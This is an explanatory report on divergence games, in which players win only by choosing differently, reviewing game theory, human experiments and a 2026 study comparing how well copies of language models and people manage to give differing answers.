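# Games that reward choosing differently: can language models be prompted to pick unpopular answers, and what does this show about their strategic reasoning?

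## What is a divergence game, and what is the best that identical players can do?

In a divergence game, players choose at the same time, without communicating, and earn a reward only if their choices differ. Suppose two copies of a language model are each asked to name any city in the world. Both earn the reward if one names Tokyo and the other names Lima, but neither does if both name Tokyo. Game theorists also call this an anti-coordination game because it reverses the rule of a coordination game, in which players earn the reward only if their choices match.

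In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models three versions of the city task. The first prompt (the written instruction that a model receives) asks only for any city. This is the picking condition, a control in which nothing depends on what anyone else says. The other two prompts add that another language model is choosing a city at the same time, and that there is a reward only if the two names match in one game, or only if they differ in the other. No money is paid; the model is only told that there is a reward. Both game prompts also include an instruction to think thoroughly before answering, which the picking prompt lacks, so the control differs from the games in slightly more than the incentive.

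People who delegate decisions to AI agents can have good reason to want those agents to choose differently from one another. When many employers screen applicants with the same noisy signals, they all make the same mistakes, and when many investors trade on the same signals, prices may carry less information. Congestion is the simplest example, since a side road is a useful shortcut only if the navigation app doesn't send everybody down it.

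### The two payoff tables

Both games have two players and the same list of n options, where n is at least 2. Each player receives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the two always succeed or fail together, so one number per cell describes the payoff to both. With five options, A to E, the coordination game looks like this, one player choosing the row and the other the column:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
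|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The divergence game swaps the ones and the zeros:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The coordination game has 5 winning cells out of 25, and the divergence game has 20. For n options, the counts are n and n × (n − 1). Every winning cell is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. But all the winning cells have the same payoffs, so the payoffs give a player no reason to aim for one over another.

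*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of two agents who each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win if the numbers match. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, while the other 9,900 would win if the goal were to differ. By this count, matching looks nearly hopeless and differing looks like it takes almost no effort. Yet people often do match, on numbers such as 1, 50 or 100, because they use the names of the options, which the payoff table leaves out.

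### Focal points and three kinds of salience

In a classic demonstration from *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), the economist Schelling (1980) asked an admittedly unscientific sample of people to name heads or tails, knowing that they and a partner would both win a prize if they named the same side. The prize was the same for two heads as for two tails, but of those who answered, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. Two people drawn at random from that group would have matched about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for two people who each toss a coin. Schelling attributed the result to a kind of conventional priority, similar to but weaker than the convention that puts A before B and C.

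Such an option is called a focal point because it stands out, so players who cannot communicate expect each other to choose it. Schelling's example is a couple who lose each other in a department store. The husband cannot simply predict where his wife will go, because she will go where she predicts he will go, and so on without end. They can meet if some place is so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. It also helps if the place is unique. Schelling tested this kind of problem on people who had to find each other using a map with one house and many crossroads. The eleven who went to the house all met, while the four who went to a crossroads each picked a different one.

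Those four failed at their task, but the same answers would have won a divergence game among themselves. Players don't always diverge so easily, as heads-or-tails shows. Suppose the prize is reversed, so that partners win only when one says heads and the other says tails. As Ballestero and colleagues point out, this is formally the same game with one player's labels switched. Players who ignored the labels would do equally well at both versions. But whatever leads one player to choose heads is likely to influence the other in the same way, and a player who notices this and switches to tails has a partner who may have noticed it and switched too. If Schelling's respondents had given the same answers under the reversed rule, random pairs of them would have won about 25% of the time, compared with 50% for players tossing coins.

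Salience is how readily an option comes to mind, and *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) distinguishes three ways it can guide a choice. Suppose the task is to write down a positive number and match a partner. Someone who writes 7 because it came to mind first is following primary salience. Someone who thought of 12 first, but writes 7 because they believe their partner will think of 7 first, is following secondary salience. Someone following Schelling salience looks for a rule that would lead both partners to the same answer if both followed it, such as "take the smallest", which picks out 1. When Schelling asked for a positive number, two-fifths of his respondents chose 1, and he thought logic was part of the reason.

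To tell these influences apart, Mehta and colleagues compared the answers people gave when matching earned nothing with those they gave when it earned a reward. The unrewarded answers show primary salience. Where the rewarded answers are more concentrated, people must have been considering what others would choose. Ballestero and colleagues based their design on this one and added the divergence game.

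Each kind of salience causes a different problem in a divergence game. Primary salience does harm when the two players are alike, because the same option occurs to both. Secondary salience identifies an option to avoid but not what to choose instead. (Theorists describe chains of such anticipation as level-k reasoning, in which a player best-responds to players who reason one step less.) Schelling salience looks for a rule that serves both players, but if the rule picks a single answer to the question, both players will give that answer. A shared rule can separate them only if it includes some randomness or refers to something in which they differ, such as their names.

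### What random choice guarantees

Choosing at random is enough for a high score. Suppose one player rolls a fair n-sided die and names the option that comes up. Whatever option the other player names, and however they choose it, the die has a 1/n chance of landing on it. The two players therefore differ with probability 1 − 1/n, which is 80% with five options, 91.7% with the twelve months, and 96.2% with the 26 letters of the alphabet.

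The argument doesn't depend on any fact about the other player, so the guarantee holds against a copy, a stranger, or even an opponent who is trying to match and knows everything about the die except how it will land. No other method can guarantee more, because if the other player rolls the die, every option has the same 1/n chance of matching it. Ballestero and colleagues prove both results, along with the counterpart for coordination games, where the same die guarantees only a 1/n chance of success, or 20% with five options. They also show that uniform random choice is the only pattern of play that ignores the labels and treats the two players alike. Judged by these guarantees, divergence is easier than coordination whenever there are more than two options.

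A guarantee describes the worst case, and a player who knows something about the other can often do better. Against someone who always says Tokyo, any other city wins every time. Two players who agree beforehand that one will say Tokyo and the other Lima never lose. Copies of one model have no such agreement, and neither can count on the other to give a known answer. How well they do depends on what could make their answers differ, which in turn depends on how a model produces an answer.

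### Copies, temperature and reasoning text

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two users who type the same request into the same chatbot are running two copies, meaning separate runs of the same model with no shared memory and no messages between them. The copies have the same weights, the numbers set during training, so they start from the same probabilities on the same prompt, but their random draws are separate. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, every answer came from an independent run of this kind, although the prompt described the other player only as "another LLM" (large language model) and did not mention that it might be a copy.

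Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities as they stand. At any other temperature T it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Low temperatures favour whatever was already likely and high temperatures even things out. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that a model considers only two cities, that each name is a single token, and that the probabilities are 80% for Tokyo and 20% for Lima:

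| Temperature | Tokyo | Lima | Chance that two copies match |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 6% | 89% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 56% |

The last column is the chance that both copies say Tokyo plus the chance that both say Lima. It cannot fall below 50% at any temperature, because there are only two cities to choose from.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is sampled token by token like the rest of the output, so two copies can diverge while they are still reasoning. If one mentions rivers and the other islands, the preceding text may almost determine which city each one names, in which case nearly all the randomness comes from the reasoning and hardly any from the final token. Researchers read the chain of thought for the reasons stated for a choice, which they seldom have when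 the players are people. Some models provide only a summary of their reasoning, which limits what researchers can learn from it.

### Two copies of the same model

A model with no randomness always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If two users send it the same prompt, they receive the same city and lose the divergence game every time. Ballestero and colleagues derive as a corollary that this setup earns the lowest possible payoff in a divergence game and the highest possible payoff in a coordination game. Choosing an obscure answer doesn't help, because if one copy picks Ulaanbaatar on the theory that hardly anyone would think of it, the other copy picks it for the same reason. The users can avoid this by running different models or sending different prompts. Adding a random number to each prompt may be enough if the model uses it.

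Now let the model be random. Call the probabilities that it gives to the n options p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. Both copies choose option 1 with probability p₁ × p₁, both choose option 2 with probability p₂ × p₂, and likewise down the list. The agreement rate, the probability that two independently drawn answers to the same question are the same, is the sum of these squares:

agreement rate = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

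The self-agreement rate is the probability that two answers from the same model and the same prompt match. In a divergence game, the expected payoff is one minus this rate, so a lower rate is better.

The agreement rate for n options cannot be lower than 1/n. Because the probabilities sum to one, the squared differences from an even share, (pᵢ − 1/n)², add up to the agreement rate minus 1/n. That sum cannot be negative, and it is zero only when every option has an even share. Two players who use the same distribution over the twelve months must therefore agree at least 8.3% of the time. The minimum is 3.8% for letters of the alphabet and practically zero for cities, because there are so many. These minimums apply to two players; in a larger group, the chance that everyone differs shrinks as the group grows.

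Suppose a model chooses A with probability 60% and B, C, D and E with probability 10% each. Two copies of it agree 40% of the time. If the model always chooses E instead, the copies always agree. If it spreads its choices evenly over B, C, D and E, they agree 25% of the time, and if it spreads them evenly over all five options, they agree 20% of the time. An unpopular answer therefore has no value of its own against a copy, and the rate of agreement depends on how widely and evenly the model spreads its choices. Avoiding A is sensible against an ordinary person who is likely to say A, but a model that has learned to do this has learned a fact about people that doesn't apply to its own copies.

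The floor applies only when both players have the same probability distribution over the options. For two different models, or one model with two different prompts, the agreement rate is the sum, over all options, of the first player's probability times the second's. This can be zero even if neither player is very random. For example, a model that names only Tokyo or Paris never gives the same answer as one that names only Lima or Oslo.

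### Measuring agreement from a list of answers

Nobody can read a model's probabilities for whole answers directly off the screen, least of all when a long stretch of reasoning text comes first. Researchers put the same question many times and count. Suppose a model has answered N times, and that m₁ of the answers were the first option, m₂ the second, and so on. The measured self-agreement rate is the chance that two different answers, drawn at random from the list, are the same:

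measured self-agreement rate = [m₁(m₁ − 1) + m₂(m₂ − 1) + …] ÷ [N(N − 1)]

Suppose a model names a letter of the alphabet 50 times, and 25 of its answers are "Q" while the other 25 are all different. An answer that occurs once has nothing to pair with, so it contributes 1 × 0 = 0. Only the Qs count, and the agreement rate is (25 × 24) ÷ (50 × 49), or 24.5%. Subtracting 1 from each count keeps the calculation from pairing an answer with itself. Without the subtraction, the rate would be 26%, and 50 completely different answers would have an agreement rate of 2% instead of 0%.

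Because of the subtraction, the measured rate for a short list can fall below the floor. If 50 answers were spread as evenly as possible over the twelve months, the rate would be 6.5%, while the floor is 8.3%. The floor applies to the underlying probabilities, so a sample can land on either side of it by chance.

Older work on matching games calls the same statistic the coordination index. Ballestero and colleagues avoid that name because a high value means failure in a divergence game. Aharon and colleagues keep it and also report a normalised version, which multiplies the index by the number of options so that uniformly random choice scores about 1 for a list of any length. The letter example scores 6.4 on this scale. The model used every letter of the alphabet at least once, so it would get the maximum score on a count of distinct answers. Yet two copies of it would pick the same letter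 about one time in four, compared with about one time in 26 if they chose uniformly at random.

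## What would strategic reasoning look like here, and how do people play?

A player who reasons strategically starts with a guess about what the other player will do. In level-k theory, a level-0 player gives whatever answer comes naturally, without thinking about the other player. A level-1 player assumes the other player is at level 0 and chooses the best reply, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on. When economists fit this theory to experiments, they usually place most people at levels 1 to 3. *Fatal Attraction* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) describes level 0 as existing mainly in the minds of higher-level players, as the starting point for their thinking.

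Suppose two players must each name a letter and win only if the letters differ. A level-0 player says A. A level-1 player expects A, so any other letter is equally good, and she says Q. A level-2 player expects Q, so any letter except Q will do, and he might well go back to A. If he does, a level-3 player faces the same problem as the level-1 player, and the reasoning repeats.

The theory doesn't specify which of the 25 remaining letters a level-1 player picks, and the results depend heavily on that choice. Modellers usually assume that players break ties at random, so a level-1 player is equally likely to say any letter from B to Z. A is then the only letter a level-2 player can be sure a level-1 player won't say, so every level-2 player says A. Every level-3 player avoids A, and every level-4 player says A. Two level-1 players agree only 4% of the time, barely more than the 3.8% minimum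 for 26 letters. Two level-2 players always agree, so one more step of reasoning takes players from nearly the best possible result to the worst. In a population where half avoid A and half say it, two people drawn at random agree 26% of the time, nearly always on A.

The closely related cognitive-hierarchy theory assumes that a player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels instead of only the level just below. If more than one in 26 of the players below a level-2 player are level-0 players, who say A, then choosing A is more likely to cause a collision than choosing any other letter, so the level-2 player avoids it too. The two theories can therefore give opposite predictions for a level-2 player.

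### Why thinking further doesn't help identical players

Two identical players who each reason their way to a single answer will choose the same one, however many steps they take. No letter is a stable answer, because a stable answer must be the best reply to itself, and the best reply to any letter is a different letter.

Most random choices fail the same test. If both players say A 10% of the time and Q 2% of the time, each would do better to move some of their choices from A to Q. When both players use the same probabilities, this incentive disappears only if every letter is equally likely, as with the fair die. It can also disappear if the players choose in different ways. Under random tie-breaking, a level-1 player and a level-2 player never match, since the first never says A and the second always does, but the rules don't specify which player should use which level.

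### Hide-and-seek

Hide-and-seek is a related game in which one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. In the 1990s the economist Ariel Rubinstein, the psychologist Amos Tversky and their colleague Dana Heller gave students a row of four boxes marked A, B, A, A. One player hid a prize in a box and the other could open only one. If both choose at random, which is the only equilibrium, the seeker finds the prize 25% of the time. The table gives the choices of 53 hiders and 62 seekers, as Crawford and Iriberri report them:

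| | A | B | A | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiders | 9% | 36% | 40% | 15% |
| Seekers | 13% | 31% | 45% | 11% |

A seeker paired at random with one of these hiders would find the prize 32% of the time. The pattern also appears in a larger sample, for which Crawford and Iriberri pooled 624 hiders and 560 seekers from six versions of the game. In that sample, 37% of hiders and 46% of seekers chose the inconspicuous A in the middle (or the box the researchers treated as its equivalent).

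Rubinstein and Tversky saw "little or no strategic thinking" in this. They thought that people avoid the ends of the row, and that hiders don't consider that seekers will avoid them too. Crawford and Iriberri thought that such a regular pattern in such a simple game probably had a strategic cause. In their model, level 0 favours the places that stand out, B and the two ends. A level-1 hider therefore chooses the middle A, and a level-2 seeker looks there. The best-fitting mixture has 19% of players at level 1, 32% at level 2, 24% at level 3 and 25% at level 4, with nobody at level 0. It explains why seekers choose the middle A more often than hiders do, without assuming that hiders and seekers think differently. Some rival models fit the data slightly better, including one in which seekers like conspicuous places and hiders dislike them. But the level-k model predicted people's first choices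 in a separate card-matching experiment better than its rivals did.

The model's weak point is that the version that fits best has to assume the end boxes are more conspicuous than the B. Wolff (2021), in *The Lottery Player's Fallacy*, asked people to rate how conspicuous each box was. For a row like this one, 91% rated the odd box highest, and no other box got more than 4%. Wolff (2017), in *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, had already tested the model using salience measures from four different experiments, and it didn't explain people's behaviour with any of them. Without an independent measure of salience that works, it is hard to tell whether the model captures how people reason or is only flexible enough to fit what they did.

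### The same kind of boxes in a divergence game

Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden tested people on the two-player divergence game, which they call Discoordination, in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?* (2014). Eighty students at the University of East Anglia played in fixed pairs, without feedback. Each pair played 18 divergence games and 18 coordination games. In each game, the players chose from a row of four or eight boxes in which one item was the odd one out, such as "love" beside "hate", "detest" and "dislike". The computer shuffled the positions. One randomly drawn game of each type counted for money, and both players earned £5 if they had succeeded in it. Another 200 students played hide-and-seek with the same rows.

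If level 0 favours the odd item, and players break ties at random, level-k theory predicts the following choices:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | odd item | odd item | odd item | odd item |
| Divergence | another item | odd item | another item | odd item |
| Hider | another item | another item | odd item | odd item |
| Seeker | odd item | another item | another item | odd item |

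The pattern repeats after level 4. In the three roles other than coordination, players at levels 1, 2 and 3 each choose the odd item in exactly one role, and level-4 players choose it in all three. So whatever the mix of levels, the odd item should get at least a third of the choices on average across those roles. It got 21.8% with four boxes and 16.4% with eight. Allowing for mistakes at the rate people made them in the coordination games lowers the predicted minimum to 31.0% and 27.6%, still well above the observed shares.

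In the coordination games, people chose the odd item 79% of the time with four boxes and 76% with eight. In the divergence games, they chose it 22.8% and 15.4% of the time, both within the margin of error of the 25% and 12.5% that random choice would give. Their other choices showed no systematic pattern either. If everyone had followed these averages exactly, with the remaining choices spread evenly, two players would have agreed 25.1% of the time with four boxes and 12.6% with eight, almost exactly the minimum. This is the closest to equilibrium play in the human evidence on one-off games. Play seems similar with open-ended questions, where people in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues agreed only 3.5% of the time when the goal was to diverge.

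This comparison uses only the totals, so it doesn't show whether each student chose at random. Forty people with forty different habits can produce the same totals as forty people choosing at random. Two strangers can succeed because their tastes differ, even if each would give the same answer every time.

In *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames* (2018), Crawford rejects the verdict on level-k theory, objecting that the test assumes the same level-0 behaviour in every game. Even a naive player can tell a game about matching from a game about differing. People who want to match may also use team reasoning, which means choosing the rule that would work best if everybody followed it, so their tendency to choose the odd item needn't show where their reasoning starts in a divergence game. This defence is reasonable, but a theory that allows a new starting point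 for each game predicts very little until somebody specifies that point in advance. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues make a similar complaint about the hide-and-seek result. They count 18 patterns that the data could have shown and calculate that plausible versions of the level-k model would have fitted seven.

### Choosing as if placing a bet

Wolff proposes a simpler account of why people cluster. He had 140 people bet on one of several boxes, with no opponent to outguess. A die then selected the winning box. A correct bet earned 12 euros and a wrong one 4 euros. He compared the bets with choices in games that used the same labels, drawing on data from over 2,000 participants in all. The most popular box among the bettors was also the most popular among hiders, and among seekers, in about 94% of cases. The figure was 50% for the divergence game and 31% for the coordination game, compared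 with 25% by chance.

Wolff concludes that once people decide they have no strategic reason to prefer any option, they pick as though playing a lottery and forget that others are picking the same way. He calls this the lottery player's fallacy, and actual lottery players commit it. In June 1977, 205 people shared a German jackpot because they had all bet on the previous week's winning numbers from the Dutch lottery. Twenty years later, 124 winners had all marked the same U-shaped pattern on their tickets.

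People who noticed this habit could exploit it by avoiding the bettors' favourites, but Wolff found no evidence that anyone did. In games not used for fitting, a model that mixed betting-like choices with uniform random choice predicted behaviour better than models that also included players who respond to the bettors. His case is weaker for the divergence game than for hide-and-seek. In the divergence game, the rank correlation between bets and choices was only 0.24, which could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Across the games he tested, the mixed model predicted only slightly better than random choice alone.

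### Groups that want to differ from other groups

*Focal points in coordinated divergence* (Heath, Ho and Berger, 2006) uses the name that Ballestero and colleagues later gave to the two-player game, but with a different meaning. In its example, the Bloods and the Crips, two Los Angeles gangs, wear red and blue respectively. A Crip has to match the other Crips while differing from the Bloods, so half the task is coordination.

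Heath and colleagues recruited adults online, gave them 13 questions, many taken from Schelling, and paid some of them a dollar per success. One group of 35 played as a minority. Each of them had to give the same answer as another minority member and a different answer from a member of the majority, and they succeeded 15.8% of the time on average. When asked to choose among 7, 100, 13, 261, 99 and 555, the majority most often chose 100, though fewer than half of them did, and the minority most often chose 13. Heath and colleagues suggest that a minority looks either for the second most obvious answer or for the opposite of the most obvious one. Either strategy would require some thought about what others will choose, but the two often give different answers, so it is easy to explain almost any result afterwards by one or the other.

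Another group of 40 only had to avoid the majority's answers, which looks more like a divergence game. They did well. On average, 82.1% of the time their answers differed from those of two randomly drawn people who were trying to match each other. Their choices fit simple avoidance of the obvious and a single step of level-k reasoning equally well, and the experiment can't separate the two because the people they had to avoid weren't trying to avoid them. Asked for a place to meet in New York, they named Zabar's deli and Ollie's noodle shop, which nobody in the other groups mentioned. But when they had to choose from a short list of presidents, 63% of them picked the obscure James Buchanan. That worked because the people they had to avoid were saying Washington or Lincoln, but it would have been a poor plan against each other. Two members of this group would have named the same president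 more than 40% of the time, compared with 20% if they had chosen randomly among the five.

### The lowest unique number

In 2007 a Swedish gambling company ran a game in which each player staked 10 kronor on a whole number from 1 to 99,999, and whoever chose the lowest number that nobody else had chosen won the prize. According to *Learning to play* (2014), a blog post about the research, an average of 53,783 people took part at a time for a prize of around 100,000 kronor.

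The rules give players a reason to differ and a reason to go low. With two players, 1 beats any higher number, so both have good reason to choose it, but if both do, nobody wins. With three players and the numbers 1 to 3, the equilibrium where everyone uses the same strategy is to choose at random, picking 1 about 46% of the time and 2 and 3 about 27% each. Players choose 1 more often because the lowest unique number wins. Each number then gives a player the same chance of winning, roughly 29%.

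Östling, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Testing Game Theory in the Field*, compared the Swedish data and a smaller laboratory version with the equilibrium for a large and uncertain number of players. Over time, play moved surprisingly close to equilibrium. Wang and Östling report in *Field and Lab Convergence in Poisson LUPI Games* that in the early rounds people chose very low and very high numbers too often and avoided round numbers. Avoiding round numbers looks like a simple attempt to avoid obvious choices. A cognitive-hierarchy model in which players also make some mistakes can account for the main departures from equilibrium.

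The close fit in later rounds is therefore mostly evidence about learning. If people abandon choices that keep failing, the group can move towards the equilibrium spread of numbers without anyone working it out or choosing at random. Someone who plays only once, with no earlier rounds to learn from, is in the same position as players in the early rounds.

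## How often do models manage to differ, compared with people?

People who play a divergence game once, without feedback, do about as well as if they chose at random. Ballestero and colleagues asked 301 people and 16 language models the same 12 questions to see how the models compare.

### The questions and the players

The questions ask for a professional athlete, a car manufacturer, a city, a colour, a disease, a flower, a food item, a geometric shape, a letter of the alphabet, a month, a positive number and a character trait. None comes with a list of options, so no answer stands out by appearing early in a list, a position language models tend to favour.

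Each question came in the three versions described for the city task. The coordination and divergence prompts differ only in which outcome earns the reward, so the two games are easy to compare. Either game is harder to compare with picking, because only the game prompts tell the model to think thoroughly.

Ballestero and colleagues put each question to each model 50 times in each condition, for a total of 28,800 answers. They left every model at its default or recommended temperature, which was 1 for half of the models and 0.5 for the other half. About 4% of the answers came back in the wrong format. The researchers used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to interpret those answers and dropped the roughly 2% it couldn't interpret.

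The human participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. All 301 lived in the United States and took part on 24 November 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 105 people to pick answers, 99 to try to match a partner, and 97 to try to differ from one. Everyone answered all 12 questions in a single session, which typically took about four minutes. They earned $1 for taking part and could earn a $1 bonus. Those trying to match or differ got the bonus if they succeeded on one randomly drawn question, while those in the picking condition had a 50% chance of getting it if all their answers were valid.

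Participants who asked a chatbot for answers would have spoiled the comparison between people and models, so Ballestero and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, hid instructions in the page to catch chatbots, and recorded when people switched browser tabs. Most people never switched tabs. Many switched once, which the researchers think was probably to copy their Prolific ID.

To measure agreement, the researchers first had to decide which answers counted as the same. Otherwise, two players could win a divergence game just because one wrote "rose" and the other wrote "roses". The researchers removed accents and capital letters, corrected spelling mistakes by hand, and used GPT-5 to merge plurals, acronyms and alternative names. They did this separately for people and models.

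They also registered their main hypothesis on 21 November 2025, before collecting any data. They expected models to be better than people at matching but worse at differing. The plan covered 15 models, but they accidentally collected data on a sixteenth and reported it too. They say that leaving out any one model doesn't change their findings.

### The average results

Both predictions were right. The table gives the average agreement rate over the 12 questions:

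| Pair of players | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of the same model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Copies of a model won the coordination game more than twice as often as pairs of people did. In the divergence game, the copies won 73% of the time, compared with about 96% for people.

The models did respond to the rules. The coordination and divergence prompts differ only in which outcome earns the reward, and agreement between copies was 45 percentage points lower with the divergence prompt. For people, the difference was 27 points. But the models started from a much higher level of agreement. Compared with picking, trying to differ reduced agreement by about three-quarters among people and by just over half among the models.

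If two players reached the minimum agreement rates for months and letters, and chose evenly among 100 valid answers on each of the other ten questions, their agreement rate would average 1.8% over all 12. People were already close to that, so models have more room to improve than people do.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, though, because the human rate comes from 97 people with different tastes and hometowns, while the model rate comes from asking one model the same question 50 times. Nobody knows how often a person would agree with an exact copy of themselves, and the rate could be much higher than 4%. It is probably fairer to compare different people with different models, which agree 9% of the time. That is still higher than the human rate, but much closer to it. The rate for copies may matter more to someone deciding whether to rely on these systems, since millions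 of people use the same few models.

### Differences between models

The average for copies hides a very wide spread. This table shows five of the 16 models, along with the average number of different answers each gave when asked a divergence question 50 times:

| Model | Picking | Coordination | Divergence | Different answers (divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65% | 75% | 11% | 19.0 |
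| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% | 12% | 18.0 |
| o4-mini | 57% | 77% | 14% | 23.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 79% | 26% | 10.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% | 93% | 1.7 |

The other 11 models had divergence rates between 12% and 42%. In all three conditions, every model agreed with itself more often than people agreed with one another. Every difference was statistically significant except the one for a small DeepSeek model in the coordination game, where it agreed with itself 39% of the time.

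Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, is the outlier. In each game, it must have given the same answer to most questions in all or nearly all of its 50 runs. Excluding it would lower the models' average divergence rate from 27% to 23%. Gemma may still have reacted to the rule, because a model that switched from always saying Tokyo to always saying Ulaanbaatar would also get the worst possible score.

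A model's final score can be a poor measure of how much it responds to the reward. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement rate fell by 63 points between picking and divergence, the largest drop of any model, yet it finished in the middle of the field. The small DeepSeek model finished far ahead, with an agreement rate of 12%, but its rate had dropped by only 15 points because it already gave varied answers when nothing depended on them.

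Three models, including Claude Sonnet 4, even agreed less often when they were trying to match than when they were just picking. The instruction to think thoroughly may be part of the reason. All three wrote almost no reasoning in the picking condition and thousands of sentences in the coordination condition, and reasoning text gives copies of a model more chances to reach different answers. If so, the extra text, rather than the reward for differing, may also explain some of the fall in agreement between picking and divergence.

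### Counting different answers

The number of different answers, shown in the last column of the table, can be misleading because a higher count does not always mean less agreement. Ballestero and colleagues report that o4-mini gave 23.6 different answers per question in the divergence condition, while a sample of 50 people gave 19.5. Yet o4-mini's answers matched each other 14% of the time, compared with 4% for people's answers.

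Such a result is possible for the same reason as in the earlier example with the letter Q. Using many different answers helps little if the model gives one of them too often. Suppose a model uses 24 different answers in 50 runs, giving one answer 19 times and spreading the other 31 runs as evenly as possible over the remaining 23. Two runs chosen at random would match 14.6% of the time. If 50 people spread themselves as evenly as possible over only 20 answers, two people chosen at random would match 3.3% of the time.

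In this case, however, the published figure for people looks like a mistake. Ballestero and colleagues report 19.5 different answers for divergence and 31.75 for picking, which would mean that people became less varied when they were trying to differ. Their list of the most common answers makes the 31.75 practically impossible. In the picking condition, five colours account for about 86% of people's answers, so a sample of 50 could include only about 12 different colours, and the question about months has only 12 possible answers. The same calculation for every question gives an average of at most about 22 different answers, far below 31.75.

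The most likely explanation is that the two figures were swapped. If so, people trying to differ gave almost 32 different answers per question, more than any model, and o4-mini doesn't beat them on either measure. The swap doesn't affect the agreement rates.

### Models that reason before answering

Ballestero and colleagues class 11 of the 16 models as reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models did better at differing. Averaging the published rates for each group gives the following:

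| | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 reasoning models | 55% | 72% | 24% |
| 5 other models | 66% | 72% | 34% |

The differences in picking and divergence are statistically significant. The gap in divergence would be wider without Gemma 3 27B, which is classified as a reasoning model but hardly reasoned. It wrote 119 sentences of reasoning in 600 divergence answers, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than 107,000. The ten reasoning models other than Gemma have an average divergence rate of 17%.

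Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o had the highest agreement in the divergence game, with Gemini at 42% and GPT-4o at 39%. The prompt told them to think thoroughly, but all three averaged less than one sentence of reasoning per answer. GPT-4o wrote only one sentence of reasoning across all 600 answers.

Reasoning models led the other models by about 10 points in the divergence game, and by 11 points in the picking condition, where there was no other player to think about. Much of their advantage in the game could therefore come from having more varied answers to begin with, rather than from better strategy. The comparison isn't decisive, because most of the other models also started to write out some reasoning once the prompt described a game. They may have gained variety from that, as well as from trying to differ.

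The groups also differ in size, maker and training, so closely related models give a better comparison. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, had a divergence rate of 32%. A reasoning model that DeepSeek built from a Llama model of the same size had a rate of 21%, despite running at a lower temperature. Microsoft's Phi-4 and its reasoning version ran at the same temperature, and the rate improved only from 28% to 24%. Reasoning seems to help in both cases, but by very different amounts.

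### Pairs of different models

When a model played against a different model instead of its own copy, the average agreement rate in the divergence game fell from 27% to 9%. This is by far the largest improvement in the main experiment, and it requires only that the two models favour different answers, not that either reasons better.

Even so, in the picking condition, pairs of different models gave the same answer 37% of the time, compared with 14% for pairs of people. Some of the model pairs came from the same company, which may have raised the average. Pairs that often matched in picking also tended to match in both games, which helps in coordination but hurts in divergence, where the players need to give different answers.

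For copies of one model, self-agreement in picking is a less reliable guide to self-agreement in divergence. The correlation between the two, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.6 across the 16 models and about 0.4 without Gemma 3 27B. With so few models, a correlation of 0.4 could easily be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with itself more often than Claude 3.5 Haiku in picking (89% versus 71%) but slightly less often in divergence (26% versus 28%).

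### How far the results apply

The human results come from English-speaking adults in the United States. Ballestero and colleagues chose a fairly uniform group because shared culture helps people find the same focal points. A more international group might match less often in the coordination game and might be even better at differing.

The incentives also differed, since only the people could earn money, though a dollar isn't a strong incentive. The researchers didn't offer the models money because the models' makers had trained them to follow instructions. The large difference between the two games suggests that the models took the stated goal into account, but it doesn't show how hard they tried.

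The more serious limit is the age of the models. Ballestero and colleagues collected their main data in November 2025, and two of the 16 models were no longer available when they ran a later variation. Further experiments varied how the prompt describes the players and how a model randomises, but they used the same set of models. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the 12-question experiment on newer models.

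Some newer models have played related games. A test posted on the forum LessWrong, *Can LLMs coordinate?*, gave 75 open prompts to five reasoning models from different companies but rewarded only matching answers. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues had copies of 13 models play games presented as payoff tables, including some that reward different choices. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the equilibrium benchmark in nearly every type of two-player game. Several smaller open models came close to the worst possible result when they had to differ.

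In a traffic game, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini repeatedly choose between two identical roads. When a daily message named the quieter road and warned that other drivers might switch to it, about 96% of the copies chose the same road. Groups of 20 people who received the same message stayed close to an even split.

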